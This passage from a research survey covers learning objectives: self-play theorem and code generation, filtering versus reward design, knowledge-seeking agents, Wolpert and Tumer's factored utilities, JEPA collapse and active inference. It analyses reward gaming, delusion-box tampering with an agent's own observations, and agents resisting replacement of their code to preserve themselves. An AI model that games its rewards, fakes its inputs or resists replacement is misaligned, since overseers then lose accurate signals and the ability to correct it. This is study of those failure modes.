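with a minimum of 0. Any theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 also scores 0, and this includes conclusions that string together unrelated alternatives. The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by this score. For example, a relevant theorem (4) with a fairly simple conclusion (1) and no unnecessary premises (0) scores 6.

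With the Guide, the share of either-or conclusions stayed close to that of the original problems. The solver also stayed slightly ahead of the one trained without the Guide throughout training. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate what share of the problems each version would eventually solve, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The difference of 1.6 percentage points is about 53 problems, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points.

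Showing the proposer the unsolved problems mattered more. When the researchers removed both these problems and the Guide, the proposer still wrote many difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary training on the original problems. The full method's estimated ceiling was 7% higher than ordinary training's. It also let the small model solve more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model solved with four attempts at each.

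People also did some of the judging. Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a long trial, read the theorems it produced, and changed the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. The rubric therefore gave a zero to the worst either-or theorems. Their absence from the final run shows that the proposer responded to the rubric, but not that a language model would have detected the problem without human help.

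*OMNI* suggested that a language model's ratings would become less reliable once a generator trained on them. Here the proposer did train on the ratings, and after people had corrected them, they stayed reliable for about 200 rounds. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what counts as useful practice changes as the solver improves.

### Filtering the problems or fixing the reward?

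A judge that changes the proposer's reward still leaves bad problems in the training data. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering the problems or improving the rewards matters more. In their main task, the proposer writes a Python program and an input for it, and the solver predicts what the program will print.

They varied the proposer's reward, the solver's reward and the filter on training data. The proposer earned 1 − p, where p was the pass rate measured against either the program's true output or the output the proposer had claimed. The solver earned reward either for giving the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts. The strict filter ran each program twice and admitted it to the training data only if it worked and printed the same thing both times. With the filter off, the system admitted anything it could parse.

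The researchers repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operations, in which every valid expression has exactly one answer, a whole number. The solver's accuracy on test problems started at about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the toy language. The table gives its final accuracy.

| Proposer's pass rate based on | Solver's reward based on | Filter | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
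| True output | True output | Strict | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | Strict | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Strict | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, training was stable under every tested reward with the strict filter and collapsed under every reward without it. A solver rewarded for agreement can earn the maximum by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. Without the filter, the solver did this within about 200 steps. With the filter, agreement and accuracy stayed close together, probably because independent attempts at a clear problem are most likely to agree on the correct answer.

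Solvers rewarded for predicting a program's true output failed for another reason. The training data filled up with programs whose output could change between runs, for instance because it depended on the order in which Python stored a set. The "true" output was therefore partly a matter of luck.

The toy language has no such programs. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for the true output in that language stayed near their starting accuracy, so they neither collapsed nor learned much. The filter was therefore necessary for stability only when the solver was rewarded for agreement or the problems could be ambiguous.

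Pu and colleagues also found what they call the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". In Python, without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the true outputs. They argue that such a proposer writes cleaner problems, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to agree on a wrong answer. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because the filter also selects clean problems, and the same pair of rewards was stable with the filter. In the toy language, the solver also ended with higher accuracy when the proposer's reward used the true outputs, 0.38 against 0.18. The experiment does show that using true outputs in the proposer's reward doesn't protect a solver that is rewarded for something other than correctness.

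The researchers let a fixed share of failing programs through the filter while rewarding the solver for agreement. At 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the test programs hardly changed. When they raised the share from 20% to 40%, test accuracy fell from 0.651 to 0.004. At 40%, the average over a broader mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level, so a team that looked only at that average would have missed the drop.

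The strict filter compares only two runs, so it can't exclude every random program. A program that prints the result of a coin toss would give the same output on both runs half the time. Despite the stability, the solver's improvement levelled off late in training, when fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were entering the training data.

### What formal checking protects

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses formal checking to avoid rewarding the solver for faulty programs. Programmers usually test code on a few examples, and a faulty program can pass all of them. In this system, the proposer writes a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what a program must do. The solver writes the program and a proof, and a checker called Verus accepts them only if the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

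The proposer isn't trained on a reward. It is shown 12 earlier problems, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's pass rate, and prompted to write a new problem at one of these levels. It therefore faces less pressure to exploit the pass rate than the proposers in R-Zero or Bailey's experiment. However, the labels control difficulty only roughly, as the solver passed 55% of the time on problems meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard.

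On one set of 274 problems, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 66% of single attempts, compared with 34% for a model that practised only on the original problems. When the researchers trained on every attempted solution without checking it, the success rate fell to 32%. Averaged over all their tests, removing the check lowered performance far more than removing the difficulty labels (5.6%) or using the same example problems in every prompt (10.6%).

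The checker guarantees that a solution meets its specification, but not that the specification is any good. The system filters out only duplicates and malformed specifications before adding the proposer's output to the training data. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, and Verus would correctly accept the proof.

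Bailey's experiment shows that this gap matters in practice. Lean verified every proof that earned the solver a reward, and the either-or theorems were true, but the proposer could still fill the solver's training with worthless problems.

### Which problems are worth solving?

One way to measure a problem's value is to see whether practising on it helps with other problems. SOAR, a method described in *CompassPlay* (2026), trains a copy of the solver on a batch of invented problems and rewards the proposer for the copy's improvement on a separate set of reference problems. A batch of coin-toss problems would earn the proposer nothing on average. This is close to rewarding progress on an audit set, but it takes a lot of compute. In *CompassPlay*'s reconstruction of SOAR, each training step required 16 extra training runs.

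CompassPlay uses an estimate that takes less compute. It calculates how the solver's parameters would change after training on an invented problem and after training on the reference problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between these two changes, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. When the invented problems were about code and the reference problems were about mathematics, solvers trained with this reward scored 1.5 percentage points higher on coding tests and 2.7 points higher on mathematics tests than solvers trained with Absolute Zero's reward.

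Comparing new theorems with a reference worked less well when the proposer could see the reference. In a test on Bailey's 3,323 problems, the prompt showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reward compared the new theorem with it. The proposer learned to copy the theorem it was shown. By round 75, 96% of its eligible theorems were close copies, and many differed only in the names. Reducing the reward when the wording was too similar brought copying below 0.5%. By round 150, the corrected version had solved 2,031 of the original problems, compared with 2,010 for a reward based on difficulty alone, and it had reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time.

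These methods can tell whether practice is useful, but only relative to reference problems that people have already chosen. A proposer that posed an important question unrelated to those problems might receive little or no reward. Systems without reference problems have even less basis for judging usefulness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their system ensures that the questions are "reasonable, safe, relevant, or interesting".

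## Does an agent that values knowledge avoid deceiving itself?

The learners described so far could only roughly estimate how much they had learned, and errors in those estimates caused several of their failures. Theorists have also studied an idealized agent that has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how much each observation teaches it. They argue that this agent has no lasting reason to fake its own observations, while several types of agent with other goals do. This argument is the best theoretical case for making knowledge a machine's objective.

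### An ideal agent

The argument uses a variant of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation. It treats its environment as an unknown computer program that turns actions into observations, and it begins by considering every possible program. An $n$-bit program gets a weight of $2^{-n}$, so simpler environments count for more. After each observation, the agent discards every program that would have produced a different one. It then predicts the outcome of each possible plan under each remaining program, and takes the action with the highest weighted average reward.

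*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent earns more reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, weighted as AIXI weights them. AIXI doesn't earn the highest possible reward in every environment, and no computer can run it exactly.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) keep this setup but replace the reward with a utility function u(h), which assigns a number to every history h of actions and observations. This lets them compare agents that predict and plan equally well but have different goals.

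### The delusion box

The delusion box is an imaginary device between the world and the agent's senses. Along with each ordinary action, the agent sends the box a program d. If the world produces the observation o, the agent sees d(o) instead. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. It stands for any real way an agent could control its own inputs, such as reprogramming a camera or the hardware that gives out reward. The agent isn't told about the box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be as confident that the box exists as each argument requires.

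For the reward-seeking agent, utility is the reward it observes, a number between 0 and 1. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it would earn without using it. If the agent tries to use the box, it can expect at least P per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. If it ignores the box, it can expect at most $Pr + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would pay the full reward of 1. Using the box is therefore certainly better when

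$$P > Pr + (1-P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With an ordinary reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. At P = 0.7, using the box gives an expected reward of at least 0.7, and ignoring it gives at most 0.65. An agent that already earns 0.9 would have to be about 91% sure. These thresholds are based on pessimistic assumptions about the box, so the agent might start using it below them.

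The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has achieved its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose a robot's goal is to see a finished wall, which takes ten steps to build, and the box can display a finished wall after one step. Building the wall is worth $2^{-10}$ and using the box is worth at least $P \times 2^{-1}$, so the robot will use the box if P exceeds 1/512, or about 0.2%.

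The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes mistakes while learning how the world works, and it makes more of them in a more complicated world. Discovering that there is a box takes fewer mistakes than learning everything behind it. Once the agent believes the box exists, it can have the box show zeros forever and never make another mistake. It therefore stops observing the world, where anything left to learn could cause an error.

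### Why the knowledge-seeker looks outside

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is

$$u(h) = -\rho(h)$$

where ρ(h) is the total weight of all the programs that fit the history h. The utility rises whenever an observation rules out some of the programs. The agent considers only how much it will know a fixed number of steps from now, so it doesn't mind learning slowly at first.

For example, suppose the agent considers eight worlds equally likely, and four of them, including the true one, contain a working box. If the agent has the box show zeros, it may discover that the box works, which rules out four worlds and lowers ρ(h) from 1 to 1/2. After that, the agent learns nothing more from the zeros, because it would see them in all four remaining worlds. If it looks at the real world instead, it can rule out all the worlds but one and lower ρ(h) to 1/8. The agent might therefore try the box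 once, but it has no reason to keep using it. This is why Ring and Orseau say only that the agent will not "consistently" use the box.

Orseau puts the idea more simply in MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). An agent can't put new knowledge into its own environment, because it already knows whatever it would put there. A cleverer program d for the box doesn't help either, because an agent that sees the real observation o can work out d(o) itself, so it always knows at least as much as one that sees only d(o).

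The formal support is weaker than this simple reasoning suggests. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, points out that the arguments about the other three agents look formal but are not complete proofs. The statement about knowledge also concerns an agent that already knows which world it is in. This agent uses that knowledge only for planning, and its utility still depends on what the history would rule out for an agent that started without that knowledge. It is like a teacher who knows the answer and chooses the demonstration that would teach a class the most. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly.

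A follow-up paper, *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011), supports this expectation by proving that the learning agent eventually does as well as the informed one, for certain ways of weighting the future. The proof covers only deterministic environments, in which the same actions always produce the same observations.

In the interview, Orseau tentatively suggests that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal that can't be faked. Hibbard disagrees and proposes an agent whose utility depends on its model of the world instead of its observations. A robot of this kind that wants a wall to exist gains nothing from a picture of one if its model is accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard adds that the delusion box exactly matches wireheading only for reward-seekers, since the other agents have no reward signal to tamper with,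 though he considers it a natural way to extend the idea.

Hibbard's approach is difficult because someone has to describe the desired state of the world in terms the agent can use. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, note that this is especially hard when the agent represents the world in a neural network that its designers can't read. Their agent instead treats rewards as evidence of what its designers want. It may take an action only if it expects the reward signal afterwards to agree with its beliefs about what they want. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent has no incentive to tamper with its rewards, but how to give it suitable initial beliefs remains an open question. A knowledge-seeker avoids both difficulties because its designers don't have to describe any desired state of the world. For the same reason, it has no preference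 for facts that are worth knowing.

### When the world is random

In a random world, Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent would be vulnerable to the noisy TV problem. Each toss of a fair coin halves the probability of the agent's history, and the agent counts this the same as ruling out half the possible worlds. Orseau acknowledges in the interview that the agent may get addicted to noise, and that one could fairly call this self-delusion. If the delusion box's programs are deterministic, the agent can get this noise from the world but not from the box.

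*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) redefines the agent's goal as information gain, the change in its beliefs about which environment it is in. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls an agent with this goal information-seeking, and an agent that maximises its expected surprise entropy-seeking.

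In the earlier two-screen example, the entropy-seeking agent would watch the coin and the information-seeking agent would watch the pattern. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two definitions coincide in deterministic environments, where no noise makes surprise differ from information.

Orseau and colleagues show that the new agent doesn't count noise as information and avoids inescapable traps. It also learns to predict what would have happened if it had acted differently. AIXI generally doesn't learn this, because it has no reason to investigate actions it expects to yield little reward.

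However, the definition of knowledge has to be exactly right. Leike and Hutter give an example in which a small technical detail misleads the entropy-seeking agent. Some of the programs it considers stop without producing another observation, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. For instance, an agent might be in one of two equally likely worlds and have two actions, "peek" and "wait". Peeking produces an observation only 10% of the time, but the observation reveals which world the agent is in. Waiting produces an observation 50% of the time, but the observation is the same in both worlds. With the raw probabilities, the agent values peeking at 0.43 bits and waiting at 0.5 bits, so it waits and learns nothing about which world it is in. If it first rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, peeking is worth 1 bit and waiting is worth 0.

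Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, see no strong argument for this and think the missing probability can equally well represent ignorance. The interpretation matters if the agent has any goal other than reward, because if the missing probability means death, the designer has to decide how much a history that ends early is worth.

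### Agents that can be changed or destroyed

So far, the agent has risked nothing by using the box, since nothing in the world can harm it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a basic assumption of AIXI, which believes that it acts on its environment from outside and that no event can overwrite its policy. But a real program runs on a computer that someone can damage or switch off.

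In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. To simplify the argument about the reward-seeker, they assume that the environment can replace this agent only with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and sets the box to show zeros. An intact reward-seeker can use the box to get the maximum reward at every step, so it can lose reward only by being replaced. If it knows its environment, it will behave exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that the mere possibility of tampering with their reward later gives advanced AI systems trained with rewards a strong reason to preserve themselves now.

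The prediction-seeker faces a harder choice. It also has an incentive to avoid replacement, because it would then see the real world again and make many mistakes. But it has to look at the world to notice threats, which also causes mistakes. The goal-seeker has a similar conflict, which it might resolve by finding somewhere safe and then using the box.

A knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, because it would learn nothing if that code were replaced with the simpleton's. But an agent that only stays intact stops learning, so Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker doesn't turn into a pure survival agent, although the threat of death makes it more timid. Their argument is indirect, because it concerns a related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever its prediction is wrong.

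Timidity can prevent learning. Ring and Orseau describe a world in which one action deletes the survival agent's code for one step and then restores it. After this happens a few times, the agent never tries that action again, even if the action later becomes harmless and useful.

### Curiosity that kills

An agent that never gives up on an action has the opposite problem. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study reward-seeking agents guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. Wherever such an agent ends up, its expected future reward approaches the best available from there. The guarantee sounds modest, since an agent stuck in a trap can still satisfy it by doing as well as the trap allows.

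Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event will either happen to such an agent or become inaccessible. The agent will therefore eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that could not find a way to destroy itself would have lost much of its power to act.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every action, and every computable sequence of actions, in every kind of situation that keeps coming up. Suppose it tries some action 50 times and then never again. Some computable environment would have looked identical up to that point but given the maximum reward forever after a 51st attempt. The agent isn't optimal in that environment, which breaks the guarantee. But if any action or sequence has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each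 time, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no way to get close to the maximum reward forever. Otherwise the agent could find such a place and stop exploring. The theorem also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. An agent wouldn't have to jump off a cliff for the 51st time if it knew enough physics to rule out that the jump would lead to paradise. The theorem doesn't specify how long destruction would take. A slightly weaker version applies to agents that become optimal only on average over time.

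The theorem is about reward-seekers, so it doesn't directly show that a pure knowledge-seeker would destroy itself. But two of the best-known agents with such guarantees, BayesExp and Inq, explore by acting as information-seeking agents whenever they expect to learn enough. Cohen and colleagues report that both end up destroyed or incapacitated even if there is a heaven. A pure information-seeker has a reason to be more careful, since if it fell into a trap it would lose everything it could have learned later. That reason weakens as the agent runs out of other things to learn, and eventually the most informative experiment left might be one it expects to be fatal.

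AIXI avoids the problem because it has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always pays 0.5, while another pays nothing until an unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth about 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent gives up, possibly too early. The researchers consider this reasonable given their theorem.

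A proposed agent called Mentee leaves its exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. It provably ends up performing at least as well as the mentor, and it asks for help less and less often. Its exploration is therefore only as safe as the mentor, and it may never investigate something the mentor would not try.

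### What an exact measure rules out

The delusion box argument shows that an agent whose utility exactly measures what it knows has no lasting incentive to tamper with its own inputs, which is one kind of wireheading. An exact measure also removes most of the reward from Yudkowsky's encryption device. A compressor with limited computing power earned almost a million bits from each new key, but an ideal information-seeker that understood the device would earn nothing, because it would have considered every possible key in advance and would treat the random choice of key as noise.

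No real system can compute this measure. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate a nearly optimal knowledge-seeker. The program's answers eventually settle on the right one, but nobody can tell in general when they have. A practical system has to stop early and use an estimate of its knowledge. It may then be rewarded for observations that raise the estimate without teaching it much.

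The ideal agent also has a perfect record of its history, so it can't earn anything by forgetting a fact and relearning it. Orseau says in MIRI's interview that he and Ring have studied agents whose memories the environment can rewrite, and that such an agent would generally have trouble noticing the changes. If a knowledge-seeker could erase part of its own memory, the same observations could look new again, and the delusion box argument would not rule this out.

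## What happens when every process in a system serves the same objective?

The ideal knowledge-seeker has a single utility function and no separate parts, but real systems have many parts that learn at the same time. Building an objective "into every process" of such a system can mean at least three things.

### One score, many copies or none

Designers can send one global score to every part of a system, as they do in end-to-end training of a neural network. A formula computes a single loss from the network's output, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would change that loss. Every weight then moves slightly in the direction that lowers it. In a network that recognises faces, some layers may come to detect edges and others eyes, even though no layer has its own score.

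Each part can instead have a local copy of the objective and apply it to its own inputs. The American researcher A. Harry Klopf proposed in his 1982 book *The Hedonistic Neuron* that brains work like this. In his theory, every neuron seeks its own excitation and avoids inhibition. If a neuron fires and more excitation follows, it strengthens the excitatory connections that made it fire.

An objective can also exist only as a consequence of the learning rule. An example is predictive coding, a theory of the brain that Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, describes as a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives the errors in return. Suppose the lowest level holds a sensor reading of 10, the highest holds a fixed expectation of 4, and the middle level holds an estimate m. The reading pulls m up in proportion to 10 − m, and the expectation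 pulls it down in proportion to m − 4, so m settles at 7. This is also the value that minimises

$$(10-m)^2 + (m-4)^2$$

which is the total squared error in the system. No part ever computes that total.

### When local success adds up

Giving each part its own score avoids having to send a global score around the system, but the parts may then interfere with each other. Wolpert and Tumer study this in computer networks, where each router decides where to send its data, in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011). They use road traffic to illustrate the problem.

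Two routes connect a pair of towns. Each has a narrow road, which takes 10x minutes when x drivers use it, and a wide road, which takes 50 + x minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and second on the other. If six drivers split evenly, each trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. Then someone builds a short link, which takes 10 + x minutes and lets drivers take both narrow roads and skip both wide ones. The first driver to use it gets there in 81 minutes instead of 83, but adds traffic to the second narrow road, which raises the total for all six drivers from 498 minutes to 524. Other drivers then switch too, until two are on each of the three possible routes. Every trip now takes 92 minutes, so the new road has made every driver worse off.

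The total cost here is just the sum of the drivers' own costs. A designer therefore can't make the parts cooperate merely by defining the system's objective as the sum of theirs. Wolpert and Tumer propose a stricter condition. Let $g_i$ be the score of part i and G the score of the whole system. Let z be the system's present course, and z′ the course that results if part i alone changes what it does. The system is "factored" if, for every part and every such change,

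$$g_i(z') > g_i(z) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad G(z') > G(z)$$

The first driver to take the link violates this condition, since that driver's own result improves while the total gets worse.

The simplest way to meet the condition is to give every part the global score G. However, when a part learns by trial and error, its effect on G is hard to separate from the effects of the others. (Backpropagation avoids this by calculating each weight's effect directly.) Wolpert and Tumer therefore reward each part with the difference between G and what G would be without that part's contribution. They call this the wonderful life utility, after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the part does, so any change in the part's behaviour changes its score and G by the same amount. With this reward, the first driver to take the link would lose 26 points instead of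 gaining 2.

In their simulations, routers that minimised the cost of their own traffic had costs up to 32% higher than routers that learned from an estimate of this score. The estimate was rough, and some compromise is hard to avoid. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* reports that a system generally can't satisfy the condition and also give every part a score that depends only on its own behaviour.

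The condition also covers only changes to one part at a time, so a factored system can get stuck if an improvement requires two parts to change together. A more serious limitation for Goodhart's law is that the condition relates each part's score only to G, not to the designers' target. If G is a flawed proxy for that target, the parts will exploit the flaw together.

### Perfect prediction without knowledge

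Suppose a weather system has two modules. The summariser turns each day's sensor readings into one number, and the predictor forecasts the next day's number. The designers reward both modules for keeping the squared error of the forecast low.

If the summary is the day's temperature and the forecast is typically wrong by 2 degrees, the squared error is 4. If the summariser reports a tenth of the temperature instead, the forecast is wrong by 0.2 and the squared error falls to 0.04. Shrinking the number further reduces the error further, and a constant summary eliminates it. The summariser then outputs 0 every day, the predictor forecasts 0, and both get a perfect score even though the summary contains no information about the weather.

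This system meets Wolpert and Tumer's condition because both modules share one score. It still fails because the summariser controls the data used to judge the forecasts. Rewarding improvement instead of accuracy wouldn't help, since replacing the temperature with a constant reduces the error from 4 to 0, the largest improvement the system can make. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent got the same result by feeding itself zeros through the delusion box, but here the sensors work normally and the information is lost inside the system.

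### Collapse in real systems

Developers face this problem in self-predictive learning, particularly in joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). An encoder turns an image or video frame into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a predictor forecasts one embedding from another, so the system doesn't have to predict every leaf on a tree. But as *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) explains, the encoder and predictor can reduce the prediction error to zero by giving every observation the same embedding. Researchers call this representation collapse. The curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues is partly protected against it because its features must also identify the agent's last action, which identical embeddings can't do.

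Collapse can also be partial, with embeddings that vary in only a few of the available directions. According to *Drive vs. Decay* (2026), the training loss may be low even when this has happened.

One remedy is to penalise embeddings that vary too little. *Vision-Predictor-Action* does this and proves that a constant encoder can't be optimal if any other encoder achieves a total loss below the constant encoder's penalty. In the weather example, suppose the temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the designers add a penalty of 10 for each degree the summary's standard deviation is below 5. A constant summary now has a loss of 50, while a summary that reports the actual temperature still has a loss of 4.

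The penalty requires the summary to vary, but not to be informative. If one of the sensors is a clock, the summariser could output 5 and −5 on alternate days. This summary varies enough to avoid the penalty, and the predictor can forecast it perfectly, so its loss is 0, which is lower than the loss from reporting the temperature.

Other designs use different safeguards against collapse. LeWorldModel, a recent JEPA, pushes its embeddings towards a bell-curve distribution that is equally wide in every direction. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) notes that this rules out a constant embedding at the optimum. Many systems also use a slowly updated copy of the encoder to produce the target embeddings, and don't train that copy to make prediction easier. *VJEPA* (2026) argues that its probabilistic version of the prediction objective discourages collapse by itself. Its proof assumes that the target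 embeddings contain information about the image. Under that assumption, an encoder that outputs a constant deprives the predictor of useful evidence and raises the loss. The proof doesn't cover a system in which the target embeddings have collapsed too.

A safeguard can also fail because it is applied in the wrong place. Some designs put a further network, the projector, after the encoder and apply the penalty to the projector's output. *SADL* (2026) found that at the start of training, a component common to all inputs dominates the encoder's output. The projector removes this component, so its own output does not show the problem, and the penalty does not correct the encoder, whose embeddings grow more and more alike. *SADL* constrains the encoder whenever its embeddings vary too little to supply the variation that the projector's output requires. After one pass through the training data,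 the encoder's effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions its embeddings use) was 3.4 to 6.4 times as high as in the same systems without the constraint, and prediction error was 20 to 303 times lower.

These methods have made collapse a manageable engineering problem, but developers can't tell from the objective whether they have avoided it. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) points out that collapsed and healthy encoders can have almost identical training curves, so it tests whether known facts about held-out data can be recovered from the embeddings. One comparison model had reasonably varied embeddings but failed this test almost completely, much like the summariser with the clock. The test resembles an audit set because someone outside the system chooses which facts the embeddings should capture.

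### Active inference

The most ambitious proposal for a single objective throughout a system is active inference. It comes from the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since 2005. According to this theory, perception, learning and action all minimise one quantity, the variational free energy:

$$F = D_{KL}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big) - \log_2 p(o)$$

Here o is an observation, s is the hidden state of the world that caused it, and q(s) is the agent's belief about that state. The first term measures how far this belief is from the ideal Bayesian one, and the second is the agent's surprise. An agent can lower F by improving its beliefs or by acting so that it observes what it expects.

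de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, describes how engineers might build robots this way. The robot's model is a graph whose nodes exchange messages with their neighbours, and these local computations together reduce the free energy, so the objective is mostly implied by the rules for passing messages. The same scheme could cover a whole robot football team. Under suitable conditions, a group of such agents can itself be described as one larger agent that minimises free energy. Its members must affect one another only through their senses and actions, each must settle its own beliefs faster than the group changes, and the group must have a stable long-run pattern of behaviour. None of these conditions guarantees that the group's behaviour is what its designers want. de Vries makes a theoretical case and offers no benchmark comparisons with other methods.

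To plan ahead, the agent estimates the free energy that each plan would lead to. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, give four versions of this expected free energy, of which one is especially easy to interpret:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s \mid \pi))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p^*(o)\big]$$

The agent favours plans π with a low G, whereas Wolpert and Tumer's G is a score, so higher is better. The first term rewards the agent for the information it expects to gain about the state of the world. The second rewards it for observations with a high probability under p\*, a distribution that describes what the agent prefers to observe.

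For example, a robot can stay at its charger, where it will certainly see a green light and learn nothing, or look into a corridor, where it will see one of two equally likely signs and gain 1 bit of information. If p\* gives the light a probability of 0.9 and each sign 0.05, the robot stays, because staying has a lower expected free energy (0.15 bits) than looking (3.32 bits). If p\* gives the light 0.4 and each sign 0.3, staying has 1.32 bits and looking has 0.74, so the robot explores even though it still prefers the light. p\* therefore determines how readily the robot explores as well as which outcomes it prefers.

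This information term is also vulnerable to the noisy TV. It counts what the agent learns about the current state of the world, so if the agent's model treats each coin toss as a new hidden state, every toss it watches adds another bit. Some versions also reward learning the rules by which the world changes, and that reward does fade once the agent knows them.

Researchers also disagree about whether all this follows from a single principle. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics. De Vries obtains it by adding two "epistemic" priors to the agent's model, although he also argues that large agents made of smaller ones would seek information anyway. Champion and colleagues find that one common definition of expected free energy yields all four versions but has no rigorous justification, while another, which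 does have a justification, yields only two.

### The dark room

Critics of the free energy principle have long argued that an agent that tries to minimize surprise should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen to it, yet animals don't behave like this. In *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), Thornton, Friston and Clark discuss this objection as a conversation.

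Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model. A dark room is unsurprising only to an agent that expects to live in one, as some cave animals do. A human expects light, company and regular meals, and would find the room more surprising the longer they stayed. In Sims's account, hunger is a prediction error, because the body's signals differ from the ones the brain predicts.

Thornton objects that if the agent may have any model, the theory becomes true by definition. He imagines four camera robots meant to film a football match, all of which minimise surprise. One expects images made of blobs, sees a pink blob and does nothing. Another expects chequered textures and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third crashes into a barrier trying to see the blob more sharply. The fourth, which understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.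 Friston answers that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model with the lowest average surprise for its environment.

That answer may be adequate for animals, because natural selection has already given them suitable expectations, but someone has to choose a machine's expectations. Ordinary beliefs change when they turn out to be wrong. If a starving agent revised its expectation of being fed in this way, it would come to expect starvation rather than act to prevent it. Sims points out that the expectations that keep an agent out of the dark room therefore can't simply update like other beliefs. The agent has to keep them whatever happens and act to make them true, so they are effectively goals.

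The mathematics supports this reading. Champion and colleagues treat the preference distribution p\* as separate from the agent's model of the world, since what an agent wants to observe differs from what it predicts. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, an agent minimises free energy by fitting the world accurately and, if it has preferences, by also bringing about the observations it prefers.

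Seth and colleagues offer another answer to the claim that an agent that minimises free energy would never leave the dark room. If the agent minimises free energy over a long period, it has to explore now to avoid surprises later, so it is curious from the start. This is a good answer, but the agent's preferences still determine how much it will give up to learn, as they did for the robot at its charger.

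### Who writes the preferences?

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) note in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that designers generally have to specify an agent's preferences, p\*, in advance, because most active inference agents can't learn them. In tasks borrowed from reinforcement learning, researchers often make a high reward the preferred observation. Such an agent has the same incentive to fake its reward as any other reward-seeker.

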